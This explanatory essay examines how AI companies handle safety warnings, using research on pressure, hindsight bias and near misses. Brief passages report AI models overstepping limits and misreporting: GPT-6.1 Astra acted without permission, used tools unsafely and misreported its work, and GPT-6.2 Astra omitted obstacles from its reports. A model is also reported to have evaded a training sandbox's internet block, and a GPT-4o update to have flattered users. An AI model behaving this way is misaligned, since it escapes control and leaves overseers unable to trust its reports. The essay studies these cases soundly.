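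The evidence partly supports both accounts. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes an earlier post in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The company had evidently tolerated his criticism for a time. But it dismissed three prominent safety researchers together, and by their account it never explained exactly what they had done wrong. An outsider can't tell from this whether OpenAI was enforcing a confidentiality rule or using one as a pretext, though someone who could read the full investigation might be able to.

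The dismissals don't count as an overridden warning under the definition used here, because no known failure followed from ignoring what the researchers said. They may still affect future warnings, because even if OpenAI had a legitimate reason, employees who don't know it can't be sure which conversations with outside experts are safe.

### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI soon afterwards and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic. He had worked there for three and a half years, helped draft its framework for catastrophic risks and overseen safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system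 and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. He wanted AI companies to work more like the nuclear and aviation industries, which build in several layers of protection.

Robinson used his own name and had seen many launches from the inside, so his opinion carries more weight than an anonymous complaint. But the passages that news outlets quoted describe OpenAI's culture and don't identify a particular warning that an executive rejected. He also wrote after the Hugging Face attack, which may have changed how he saw earlier launches. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary, as it had done with GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed to fight for a change of approach but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

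### Anthropic's commitment to pause

A company can also avoid overruling a warning by first changing the rule it would rely on. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and specified safeguards for them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold.

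Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own, though it has made some commitments that apply if its rivals do the same. It also promised to publish safety goals, which it does not consider binding, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

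The main reason given for the change in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This resembles the race model, although Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

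Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with competition. Its thresholds had proved hard to measure. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Some safeguards that later levels might require, such as protecting a model from the most capable government hackers, might be impossible for one company. Anthropic said it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

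A company that quietly defines a danger level to suit its next product is harder to catch than one that announces it is dropping a promise. Anthropic published and explained its new policy, unlike Mark Withnell, who quietly removed averaging from the Robodebt proposal. There is no public evidence that Anthropic made the change to release a model that would have failed under the old rule.

Critics reply that the commitment mattered because it would bind Anthropic when pausing became expensive. A board member defended the change as a way to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens once he heard them. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the blog thezvi, says that many outsiders think Anthropic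 broke its word, and asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

The critics are right that the change removed a protection. Under the old policy, an employee who thought a model had passed a threshold without adequate safeguards could point to a rule that required a pause. That employee now has to persuade managers that a pause is worthwhile, and the managers can answer that competitors would carry on. Anthropic says it revised the policy three more times by the end of May, so employees and outsiders also have to keep track of which version applies.

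Anthropic still paused after dropping the commitment. On November 30, 2026, it stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). In an essay that month, its chief executive wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic chose to pause in November, but its own policy no longer contained the 2023 requirement.

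## Surveys and statistical studies of pressure and safety

The employees who warned OpenAI about monitoring can describe what happened at one company, but a good survey could show how often AI workers elsewhere raise similar concerns or keep them to themselves. Statistical studies can test whether organizations under pressure cause more harm on average, because the studies also include organizations where nothing went badly wrong. The best of these studies are about factories, drugs and airlines.

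### The 82% figure

In October 2026 Movchan Agency, a British public relations firm, published a survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. According to *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

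The question was much broader than that article's headline, which says that 82% "stay quiet on safety". Someone who didn't mention that a chatbot got dates wrong, or that a sales pitch exaggerated the chatbot's abilities, would count the same as someone who kept quiet about a model they thought could help build a weapon. Staying quiet in a single meeting was also enough to count, even if the person emailed their manager about the problem afterwards.

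How Movchan found its respondents matters even more. There is no public register of AI workers from which to draw a random sample, and people in a paid online panel may describe themselves as AI workers when they only sell or use the technology. People with a grievance are also more likely to answer. Suppose that 30% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern and were three times as likely as their colleagues to take part. The survey would then report 56%, however many people answered it.

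The Movchan agency's record is another reason for caution. That summer, the news site Futurism found that the agency had pitched stories to journalists under the names of more than a dozen invented publicists, some with AI-generated or stock photographs. Its founder, Nadya Movchan, called this a temporary measure after a problem with the firm's email, but journalists found such pitches dating from 2025, according to Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026). PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026) reports that the agency's clients said they had not known about this.

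Movchan, as a PR firm, benefits from a startling statistic, and it had recently deceived the journalists it wanted to report its work. That doesn't show it also invented its survey respondents, but the 82% shouldn't count as evidence about AI safety warnings unless someone independent can examine the answers and how Movchan collected them.

### Other surveys of people who build software

Older surveys used different questions and produced very different results. In a 2023 survey by BCS, the British professional body for computing, 19% of respondents said they had faced an ethical challenge at work in the past year.

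The same year, the polling company Survation questioned 280 software engineers for Engprax, a software auditing firm. Computer Weekly's *Software engineers worry about speaking out* reports that 53% had suspected wrongdoing at work, which could mean anything from fraud and bribery to health and safety risks. Of the 116 who reported it to their employers, 75% said they faced retaliation, such as being denied a promotion.

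These figures imply that most engineers who suspected wrongdoing spoke up. If all 116 who reported wrongdoing were among the 53% who suspected it, or about 148 people, then almost four in five reported their suspicions. This is hard to reconcile with an industry in which 82% stay silent, although fraud is easier to recognize than an unsafe model. Engprax also found that 59% of those who did not report wrongdoing feared retaliation from management, but by the same arithmetic that would be only about 19 people.

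Surveys of people who use AI at work are less relevant. In a survey by the AI company Writer, three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behavior, according to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*. Most respondents presumably had no say in how the system was built or released.

Academic research on AI developers is more careful but seldom produces a percentage. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of the people who do this work. More than 120 mentioned that companies often give responsible AI, which includes safety, fairness and privacy, a lower priority than other AI development. The studies largely agree, but this doesn't mean that three-quarters of AI workers feel this way. Only 28 studies used surveys, with an average of 201 participants, while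 106 used interviews, with an average of 27. About 80% included participants in the US, and only nine included anyone from Asia. The review also found progress, including more formal policies and wider use of tools for checking models.

Interviews are better at explaining why people don't act. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research who could easily name the risks of their systems and the safeguards they wanted. They blamed deadlines, box-ticking compliance and rewards for speed, and said that raising concerns harmed them professionally. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) similarly found that AI professionals put speed and scale ahead of their own ideals of fairness to meet business or institutional goals.

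For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on project meetings at one organization. Responsible AI came up only once, in passing, in the meetings to which the organization's governance team was invited. Staff treated it as a minor risk compared with client deadlines. One data scientist, when asked about possible concerns, immediately said there were none. If that is typical, many AI workers have no warning to suppress because they never looked for hazards. Interviews may miss these people, since someone who has never thought about AI ethics is unlikely to volunteer for a study of it.

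None of these studies focuses on the companies building the most powerful models. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees with concerns, is trying to fill this gap with an anonymous survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions, developed with Coventry University, cover which concerns people could raise, what stops them, and how companies evaluate the concerns they hear. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer. It plans to publish a report.

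AIWI's survey should be far more informative than Movchan's, but staff choose whether to take part, and those who trust a whistleblowing organization may have more complaints than their colleagues. Boeing avoided part of this problem when it asked its authorized representatives about "undue pressure", because it knew whom it had asked. An AI company could also question a known group of staff and publish the response rate.

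Fear of dismissal may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a question about being fired would miss subtler consequences. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation".

### Injuries at firms that just meet forecasts

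Surveys can show that people feel pressured, but not that the pressure hurts anyone. The accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel looked for a link between pressure and harm in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017). Stock analysts forecast a company's earnings, and its share price often drops if the earnings fall short. A company that exactly meets the forecast or barely beats it is therefore more likely to have strained to reach it.

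Caskey and Ozel combined analysts' forecasts with injury records that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration collected from individual workplaces. In companies that met or just beat the forecast, about one worker in 24 was injured or became ill from work during the year. That rate is around 12% higher than in companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably, where it was about one in 27.

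This pattern rules out two simple explanations. If injuries were higher only because struggling companies are more dangerous, they should have been highest at companies that missed their forecasts. If the cause were a busy year, with more orders and more tired workers, injuries should have been highest at companies that comfortably beat their forecasts. Caskey and Ozel also found heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending at the companies that only just met or beat their forecasts.

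The link was stronger where unions were weak and where a company's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims. The incentive theory predicts this, because such companies bear less of the cost when someone gets hurt. But companies were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups could still differ in ways the data don't show.

Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw had found in 2016 that injury rates rose when companies had more debt or lost cash, and fell when they received a windfall. The role of analysts is less clear. Daniel Bradley, Connie Mao and Chi Zhang reported in 2022 that injuries increased when companies lost analysts because brokerages had closed or merged. Analysts may therefore both push managers to cut corners and make it harder for them to get away with it.

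### Drugs approved just before a deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, covers the situation most like a software release. In 1992 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration target dates for deciding on new drugs. Approvals then bunched up in the last weeks before each date.

Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the two months before their deadlines with drugs approved at any other time. Drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later getting the agency's most serious warning label. These estimates are very imprecise because safety withdrawals are rare. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

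Another possible explanation is that reviewers leave difficult drugs until last. The comparison group partly addresses this because it included drugs approved after the deadline, which should have included some of the most difficult cases. Staff at the drug agency disputed the data in a letter to the same journal, and the team published corrections but defended its conclusion. Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern in a larger analysis in 2012, which suggested that deadlines had cut short the final discussions about a drug.

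In a more convincing test in 2021, Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li showed that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the end of the month and just before national holidays, and that these drugs cause more serious side effects. Holidays don't affect how dangerous a drug is, and reviewers trying to finish their work before one would be expected to do the easy cases first, which should make the drugs they approve then safer.

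Deadlines can still be worth having. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker approvals under the 1992 law had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000. Adding review staff as a deadline approaches may be better than removing the deadline.

### Airline profits and accidents

Nancy Rose studied a slower kind of pressure, low profits, in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990). She followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and asked whether airlines had more accidents the year after their profits fell. Using the previous year's profits avoids blaming low profits for an accident that itself reduced them by scaring passengers away.

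Less profitable airlines had more accidents, but the effect was modest. An operating margin five percentage points higher was associated with roughly 5% fewer accidents the following year. The link was strongest among smaller airlines, and it also appeared in Rose's data on incidents, which are less serious and more common than accidents.

Poor management could explain both low profits and accidents. Accidents are also so rare that results depend on the airlines and years a researcher chooses. Devra Golbe found no clear relationship in 1986, whereas Gregory Noronha and Vijay Singal found in 2004 that airlines with better credit ratings were safer. Accident rates also kept falling after the US deregulated airlines in 1978, even though competition increased. This decline shows that fiercer competition need not make an industry more dangerous overall, but it doesn't refute Rose, because better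 aircraft and strict federal inspection could have outweighed any harm from the extra pressure.

### What AI incident databases leave out

These three studies link pressure to harm, but none measured whether anyone had warned of it. They therefore support only part of the argument that pressure leads managers to override people who turn out to be right. Researchers could try to test both parts for AI, but the data don't exist yet.

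The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, relies mostly on news reports. A standard entry gives the date, a description, the alleged developer and deployer of the system, and the people harmed. It has no field for earlier warnings, so a warning appears only if a journalist discovered it. AIWI has published 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of AI insiders who raised concerns, but people who kept quiet, or whose managers quickly fixed the problem, are unlikely to appear in its collection.

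New laws will produce better records. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California and the EU now require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. In California, a report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The report doesn't have to mention earlier warnings, but the same law requires large developers to let employees report dangers anonymously and to tell senior executives about those reports every quarter. The biggest AI companies will therefore have records of both warnings and incidents, but nobody outside the companies will be able to compare them.

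A usable dataset would need to contain:

- every warning in a given period, whether or not harm followed, with its date and original wording
- who received it, what they decided and what reason they gave at the time
- the planned release date, any change to it, and recent releases by competitors
- harm and near misses afterwards, judged by someone who doesn't know how managers responded to the warning
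- how many people used the system, since a popular product will produce more reports of harm

Studies of safety warnings need to include the warnings after which no harm followed. A company might override 100 warnings and act on 100 others, with the hazard causing harm in four of the overridden cases and two of the others. A database of incidents would show that two-thirds of the harm followed an overridden warning, but not that no harm followed 96 of the 100 overridden warnings, or that acting on a warning sometimes failed to prevent harm.

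The dataset would also have to be large. To reliably detect a 12% difference like the one Caskey and Ozel found, researchers would need about 2,400 comparable incidents, even if half of the companies' activity took place under pressure. They could need only a few dozen to detect a fivefold difference like the one for drug withdrawals.

### Do these findings apply to AI?

Pressure was associated with more harm in three very different settings, and the same is probably true in AI development, because software developers can also be affected by tiredness, budget cuts and shortened reviews. The size of the effect almost certainly doesn't carry over, because it ranged from a few percent to several hundred percent even among these industries.

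The drug studies are the most relevant because they concern people who must judge a product's safety by a deadline, as OpenAI's testers did when they had one week to evaluate GPT-4o. An AI company can postpone a release more easily than a drug regulator can miss a deadline, but it also profits from the release.

The biggest difference is that a developer can change software after release. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, whereas a dangerous drug can stay on the market for years. If a fault is easy to notice and its effects are reversible, a rushed release does less damage, and early use may reveal problems that more testing would have missed. This argument doesn't apply when the harm happens before anyone can respond, as in a car crash, or before release, as at Hugging Face. It is also weak for faults that users like, such as flattery.

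Airline finances are a poor guide to AI companies, many of which spend investors' money and don't expect to make a profit yet. A rival's launch is probably a better measure of the pressure on them. Frequent releases make this easier to study than drug approvals. A researcher could compare models that a company released soon after a competitor's with its other models, counting the serious faults that emerged in the first few months. The companies would have to disclose those faults consistently, and at present each decides which ones to publish, apart from the few that the law requires it to report.

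## Experiments on how people judge warnings

Researchers with records on thousands of workplaces or drugs can measure how often pressure and harm occur together, but not how an individual manager weighs a warning. Psychologists study this by giving different groups of people the same facts about a risky decision and varying only the outcome. People in these experiments tend to discount a danger when nothing has gone wrong yet, and to overestimate how obvious it was after something has gone wrong. The results help explain why managers override warnings, but they are also a reason to be cautious about any account written after a disaster.

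### Near misses that look like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. In different versions of the story, the manager's mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both differently from the manager whose mission failed.

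In a second set of studies, participants who had learned about earlier near misses chose the riskier of two options more often than those who had not. The danger felt smaller to them, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

It is reasonable to be slightly reassured by a safe flight. Suppose an engineer thinks a damaged seal destroys either one flight in 10 or one in 100, and considers the two rates equally likely. The average risk is then 5.5%. The engineer should lower this estimate to about 5.3% after one safe flight and about 3.5% after ten. One safe flight is therefore almost no evidence of safety, and if the seal comes back more damaged than expected, the estimate should probably go up.

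Vaughan's account of normalization of deviance at NASA depends on people feeling safer after near misses, but other things at NASA also changed during those years. Dillon and Tinsley deliberately varied the near miss in their experiments, and people felt safer even without a launch schedule or years of shared habits. However, their participants judged short scenarios, whereas NASA's engineers met, argued and revised their written standards. The experiments make Vaughan's explanation more plausible but can't show how much normalization of deviance contributed to the Challenger decision.

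The same researchers found a similar effect with hurricanes. People who knew about earlier lucky escapes were less inclined to protect themselves (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011, *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*).

How a near miss is described also affects how careful people are afterwards. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action, using scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists, explains that people become much less careful if the description stresses how well they coped. If it stresses that only luck saved them, they take about as many precautions as people who never heard of the near miss. After the April 1985 shuttle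 flight, for example, Thiokol could have said that the backup ring had done its job, or that the primary ring had failed and only the backup was left.

AIHA calls the research on this "unequivocal", which is too strong. Dillon's article for PreventionWeb describes a field study of two hurricanes in 1996. People in South Carolina evacuated before the first, which missed them, but this false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about the second. A false alarm that people acted on may affect later decisions differently from a danger they ignored and survived. If so, delaying a release for a hazard that turns out not to exist should not make staff much more likely to ignore the next warning.

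Leaders may be able to counteract the complacency. Peter Madsen studied NASA's records of anomalies and found that the agency recognized more near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of its projects, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. The shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003, launched in a period when NASA reported few near misses. Madsen's finding is only a correlation, because NASA did not change its leaders' messages at random.

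### What people think they would have known

The best-known experiments on hindsight bias are from 1975. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper, Fischhoff (2003) describes giving students 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, each with four possible endings. One group was not told the ending. Each of the four other groups was told that a different ending was the true one, so most of them received false information. All five groups then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

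One account described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who thought the British had won gave it 57%. Across all the accounts, learning an ending made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The students also rated how important each fact had been, on a seven-point scale. Those who thought the British had won gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses," while those who thought the Gurkas had won gave it 4.1. Similarly, someone who knows that a faulty sensor brought down two aircraft will find an engineer's email about that sensor more important than the other emails sent that day.

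Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they didn't know the ending, but the average effect was still 9.2 points. In a third experiment, he asked students to guess the answers of people who really didn't know, which is roughly what anyone does when judging what Boeing's or Uber's managers should have seen. The effect was 8.7 points.

People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students how likely various events were. Weeks or months later, if the students believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

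FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means about 73% of people who know an outcome would rate it as more likely than the average person who doesn't know it does, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

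One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in its main analysis. Pooling all its comparisons gave an effect of 0.12, which would lower the 73% to about 55%. FORRT also lists a 2024 study as a failure, but its description is so similar that the two may share data. Hindsight probably has an effect, but the size varies a lot, so it would be wrong to assume it explains every harsh judgment of an organization.

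### Judging the decision by its result

Outcome bias affects how good a decision seems, even if everyone agrees on the odds. It differs from hindsight bias, which affects how likely an outcome seems. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which undergraduates judged medical decisions and gambles. The students rated the thinking, or the decision-maker's competence, more highly when things turned out well, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

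The first of these studies had only 20 participants, each of whom rated decisions with both good and bad results. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people and showed each person either the good or the bad results, so that nobody could compare the two. The results still affected how people rated the decisions.

Dillon and Tinsley's rating study also tests outcome bias, although its lesson seems to be the opposite. People see a manager who goes ahead despite a warning as competent if, by luck, nothing goes wrong, and as reckless if something does. Both judgments depend on the result and are weak evidence of whether the decision was sensible.

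### The engineer's memo and the flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, came closest to testing how people judge an overridden warning. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about whether the city of Duluth should employ someone to watch a new drawbridge through the winter. A civil engineer testified about a memo that warned of several hazards, including a flood if ice or debris got stuck under the bridge. The memo recommended considering a winter operator. A city official called the engineer overzealous.

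The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring the operator made sense only if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year. Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing before anything had happened. Others heard nearly the same evidence at a trial. By then the city had declined to hire an operator, and a barge had lodged under the bridge and caused a flood that damaged a bakery. This second group had to decide whether the city should have known that the risk was above 10%.

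| What the students heard | Students who favored the operator or held the city liable |
|---|---|
| Planning hearing, before any flood | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Trial after the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Trial after the flood, with instructions to avoid hindsight | 14 of 25 (56%) |

The gap is 33 percentage points when the two trial groups are combined, but the sample was small, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 points. People are also more inclined to assign blame in a trial than in a planning hearing, which might explain part of the gap.

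Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the planning group could have been the one that was wrong, because people may underestimate disasters that haven't happened yet, which would fit the near-miss experiments. But the evidence participants heard seems to favor the city. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and a flood also required something to block the bridge. On those figures, the city was right not to pay for an operator, even though the engineer had identified a real hazard.

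### Does it help to warn people about hindsight?

The judge in the third version told students that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the event could have turned out differently. These instructions made almost no difference. Other researchers had urged people to try harder and paid them for unbiased answers, also without success. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence compares such biases to optical illusions, which remain convincing even to people who know about them.

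Some methods have worked better. Kamin and Rachlinski cite experiments that reduced hindsight bias by making people write down reasons why other outcomes could have happened, or list the facts that supported each possibility. Their own instructions only encouraged students to imagine alternatives, and the students may not have done so. No known method removed the bias completely.

The only sure way to keep hindsight out of judgments about a warning is to ask people who don't know the outcome. A court can hardly hide from a jury that an accident happened, but a researcher could remove names and dates from old warnings and ask engineers to rate them without saying which ones came true.

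### Warnings before launches that went well

Even unbiased judges would misjudge warnings if they saw only the failures. Suppose a company goes ahead with 1,000 launches regardless of objections, and 20 fail badly. Someone had warned of a problem before 18 of those 20, but also before 300 of the 980 that went well.

| | Failed | Went well | Total | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 300 | 318 | 5.7% |
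| No warning | 2 | 680 | 682 | 0.3% |

Although 94% of the launches with warnings went well, the warnings were informative, because a launch with a warning was almost 20 times as likely to fail as one without. An investigator who studied only the failures would find an ignored warning in 90% of them, and might wrongly conclude that ignoring a warning usually leads to disaster.

The 90% figure alone can't show that the warnings were informative. If people had also warned of problems before 90% of the successful launches (882 of them), the failure rate would have been 2% with or without a warning. The investigator would still have found warnings before 18 of the 20 failures, but they would have been useless for predicting failure.

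This is selection on the outcome, and most case studies of disasters involve it. Tinsley, for example, has written that many man-made disasters follow near misses. That is probably true, but near misses could be just as common in organizations that never have a disaster. To learn how good Boeing's engineers were at spotting dangers, someone would need to count their emails about parts of the plane that turned out to be fine as well as those about MCAS.

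### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made a related argument in her 1962 book about Japan's 1941 surprise attack on Pearl Harbor. Many people had blamed President Roosevelt and Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the US fleet there, for missing signs of the attack. Fischhoff writes in *Judgment and Decision Making* that the book strongly influenced his experiments by showing how hindsight led to this blame.

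Wohlstetter called relevant information "signals" and irrelevant or misleading information "noise". "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear," she wrote, but beforehand it had several conflicting meanings. The Americans had plenty of information before the attack, but much of it pointed to other targets or to no attack at all.

The table of launches records every warning as a yes or no, but at Pearl Harbor, people first had to recognize which messages were warnings. The OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board may have faced the same problem.

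Wohlstetter concluded that nothing can provide certainty and that "our plans must work without it." This is an argument for safeguards that don't depend on anyone recognizing the right warning, such as a second sensor on an aircraft or a second person in a test car. It also makes it fair to criticize an organization without such safeguards, even if nobody there could have known which failure was coming.

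### Why an unlikely warning can deserve a check

A precaution can be worthwhile even when failure is unlikely, so the 94% isn't a reason for managers to ignore warnings. In the Duluth case, a 15% chance of a flood would have justified hiring the operator, even though most winters would have passed without a flood.

Managers also have more options than launching or delaying. Suppose that in the example above each failure costs $100 million, each delay costs $10 million and always fixes the problem, and a $1 million test shows whether a warning is correct. The company could respond to the 318 warnings in three ways:

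- Launching every time would cost $1.8 billion, from 18 failures.
- Delaying every time would cost almost $3.2 billion.
- Testing every warning and delaying only the 18 launches with a real problem would cost about $500 million.

Overriding the warnings is cheaper than obeying all of them, so a manager who considers only those two options can defend going ahead. But checking is by far the best choice, and it remains better than launching every time as long as a test costs less than about $5 million. Real tests miss some problems and raise false alarms, which would reduce the savings. Still, a company can be at fault for not checking a warning it had good reason to think was wrong. OpenAI cited hindsight in its report on the Hugging Face attack, but hindsight is a weaker excuse for not checking, because an unexplained alert is clearly worth investigating when it appears.

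A disaster can also be evidence about the earlier risk. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, criticizes courts for not systematically considering whether an outcome is evidence of how likely it was or how well someone decided. NASA's engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle a thousand times higher than its managers did, and a loss on the 25th flight, after 24 safe ones, was nearly 800 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. It was therefore not biased to trust the engineers' estimate more after the loss, but it would be a mistake to assume that the managers had this evidence before the launch.

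### Rules for reading a case

Hindsight and selection are easier to guard against with a fixed procedure than with good intentions. These rules should help:

- Reconstruct everything the decision-makers saw that week, including good test results and warnings about other hazards. For Robbie Miller's email, that would mean the rest of the executives' messages between March 13 and 18, 2018.
- Count the warnings that proved false, ideally from the same people over the same period. If nobody has the number, treat the warning's accuracy as unknown.
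- Look for warnings that managers acted on, because a company that overrode one and heeded 50 is different from a company that overrode all 51.
- Before deciding whether the failure was foreseeable, write down at least two other ways events could have gone and the facts that pointed to each.
- Give more weight to documents from before the failure than to anyone's memory of what they predicted.
- Ask separately whether the organization should have stopped and whether it should have checked. It may be reasonable to answer no to the first and yes to the second.
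- When a near miss came first, ask what would have happened with slightly worse luck, and whether anyone at the time asked the same thing.

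## Cases where safety objections delayed or stopped a release

An investigator could follow all of those rules and still not know why managers ignore some warnings and act on others. The investigator can learn this only by also studying cases where a company delayed or stopped a release.

Cases where a safety objection delayed or stopped a release are harder to find than cases where one was overridden, because companies seldom explain why they dropped a product and there is no accident to investigate. Judging motive in these cases also means asking whether the company held back because of the warning or would have waited anyway, rather than whether pressure led it to ignore the warning.

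### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its testers had found that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

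The fault was related to an improvement. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up on difficult tasks. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. By holding off on the release, OpenAI gave up an improvement its customers would have liked.

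The testers could also show that the model did worse on alignment tests than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. In 2025, the people who tested the flattering GPT-4o update had said only that it felt slightly off, and OpenAI overruled them.

NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes that the announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and a White House meeting between AI executives and President Trump. In *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (2026), the software developer Reece presumed that OpenAI had coordinated the story with The Wall Street Journal so that nobody would expect the model at the conference. That is plausible, since Jain gave the newspaper an interview, but such coordination would be a reason to suspect the timing of the announcement and not the test results.

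OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny after the Hugging Face incident. Three days earlier, it had disclosed that another model had got around a block on internet access during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for more than two hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models. A few weeks later, releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been very hard to defend.

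Months earlier, when OpenAI's tests drew much less public attention, two employees emailed executives about monitoring, and the executives reportedly put speed first. The company and its competitors were the same both times, so public scrutiny may explain why the second warning succeeded. The testers' better evidence could also explain it. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI argued for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, so the objection may have met little resistance.

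OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That was two and a half to seven weeks later than an October launch. OpenAI's safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says the successor performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of misleading reports, so the delay had not fully solved the problem.

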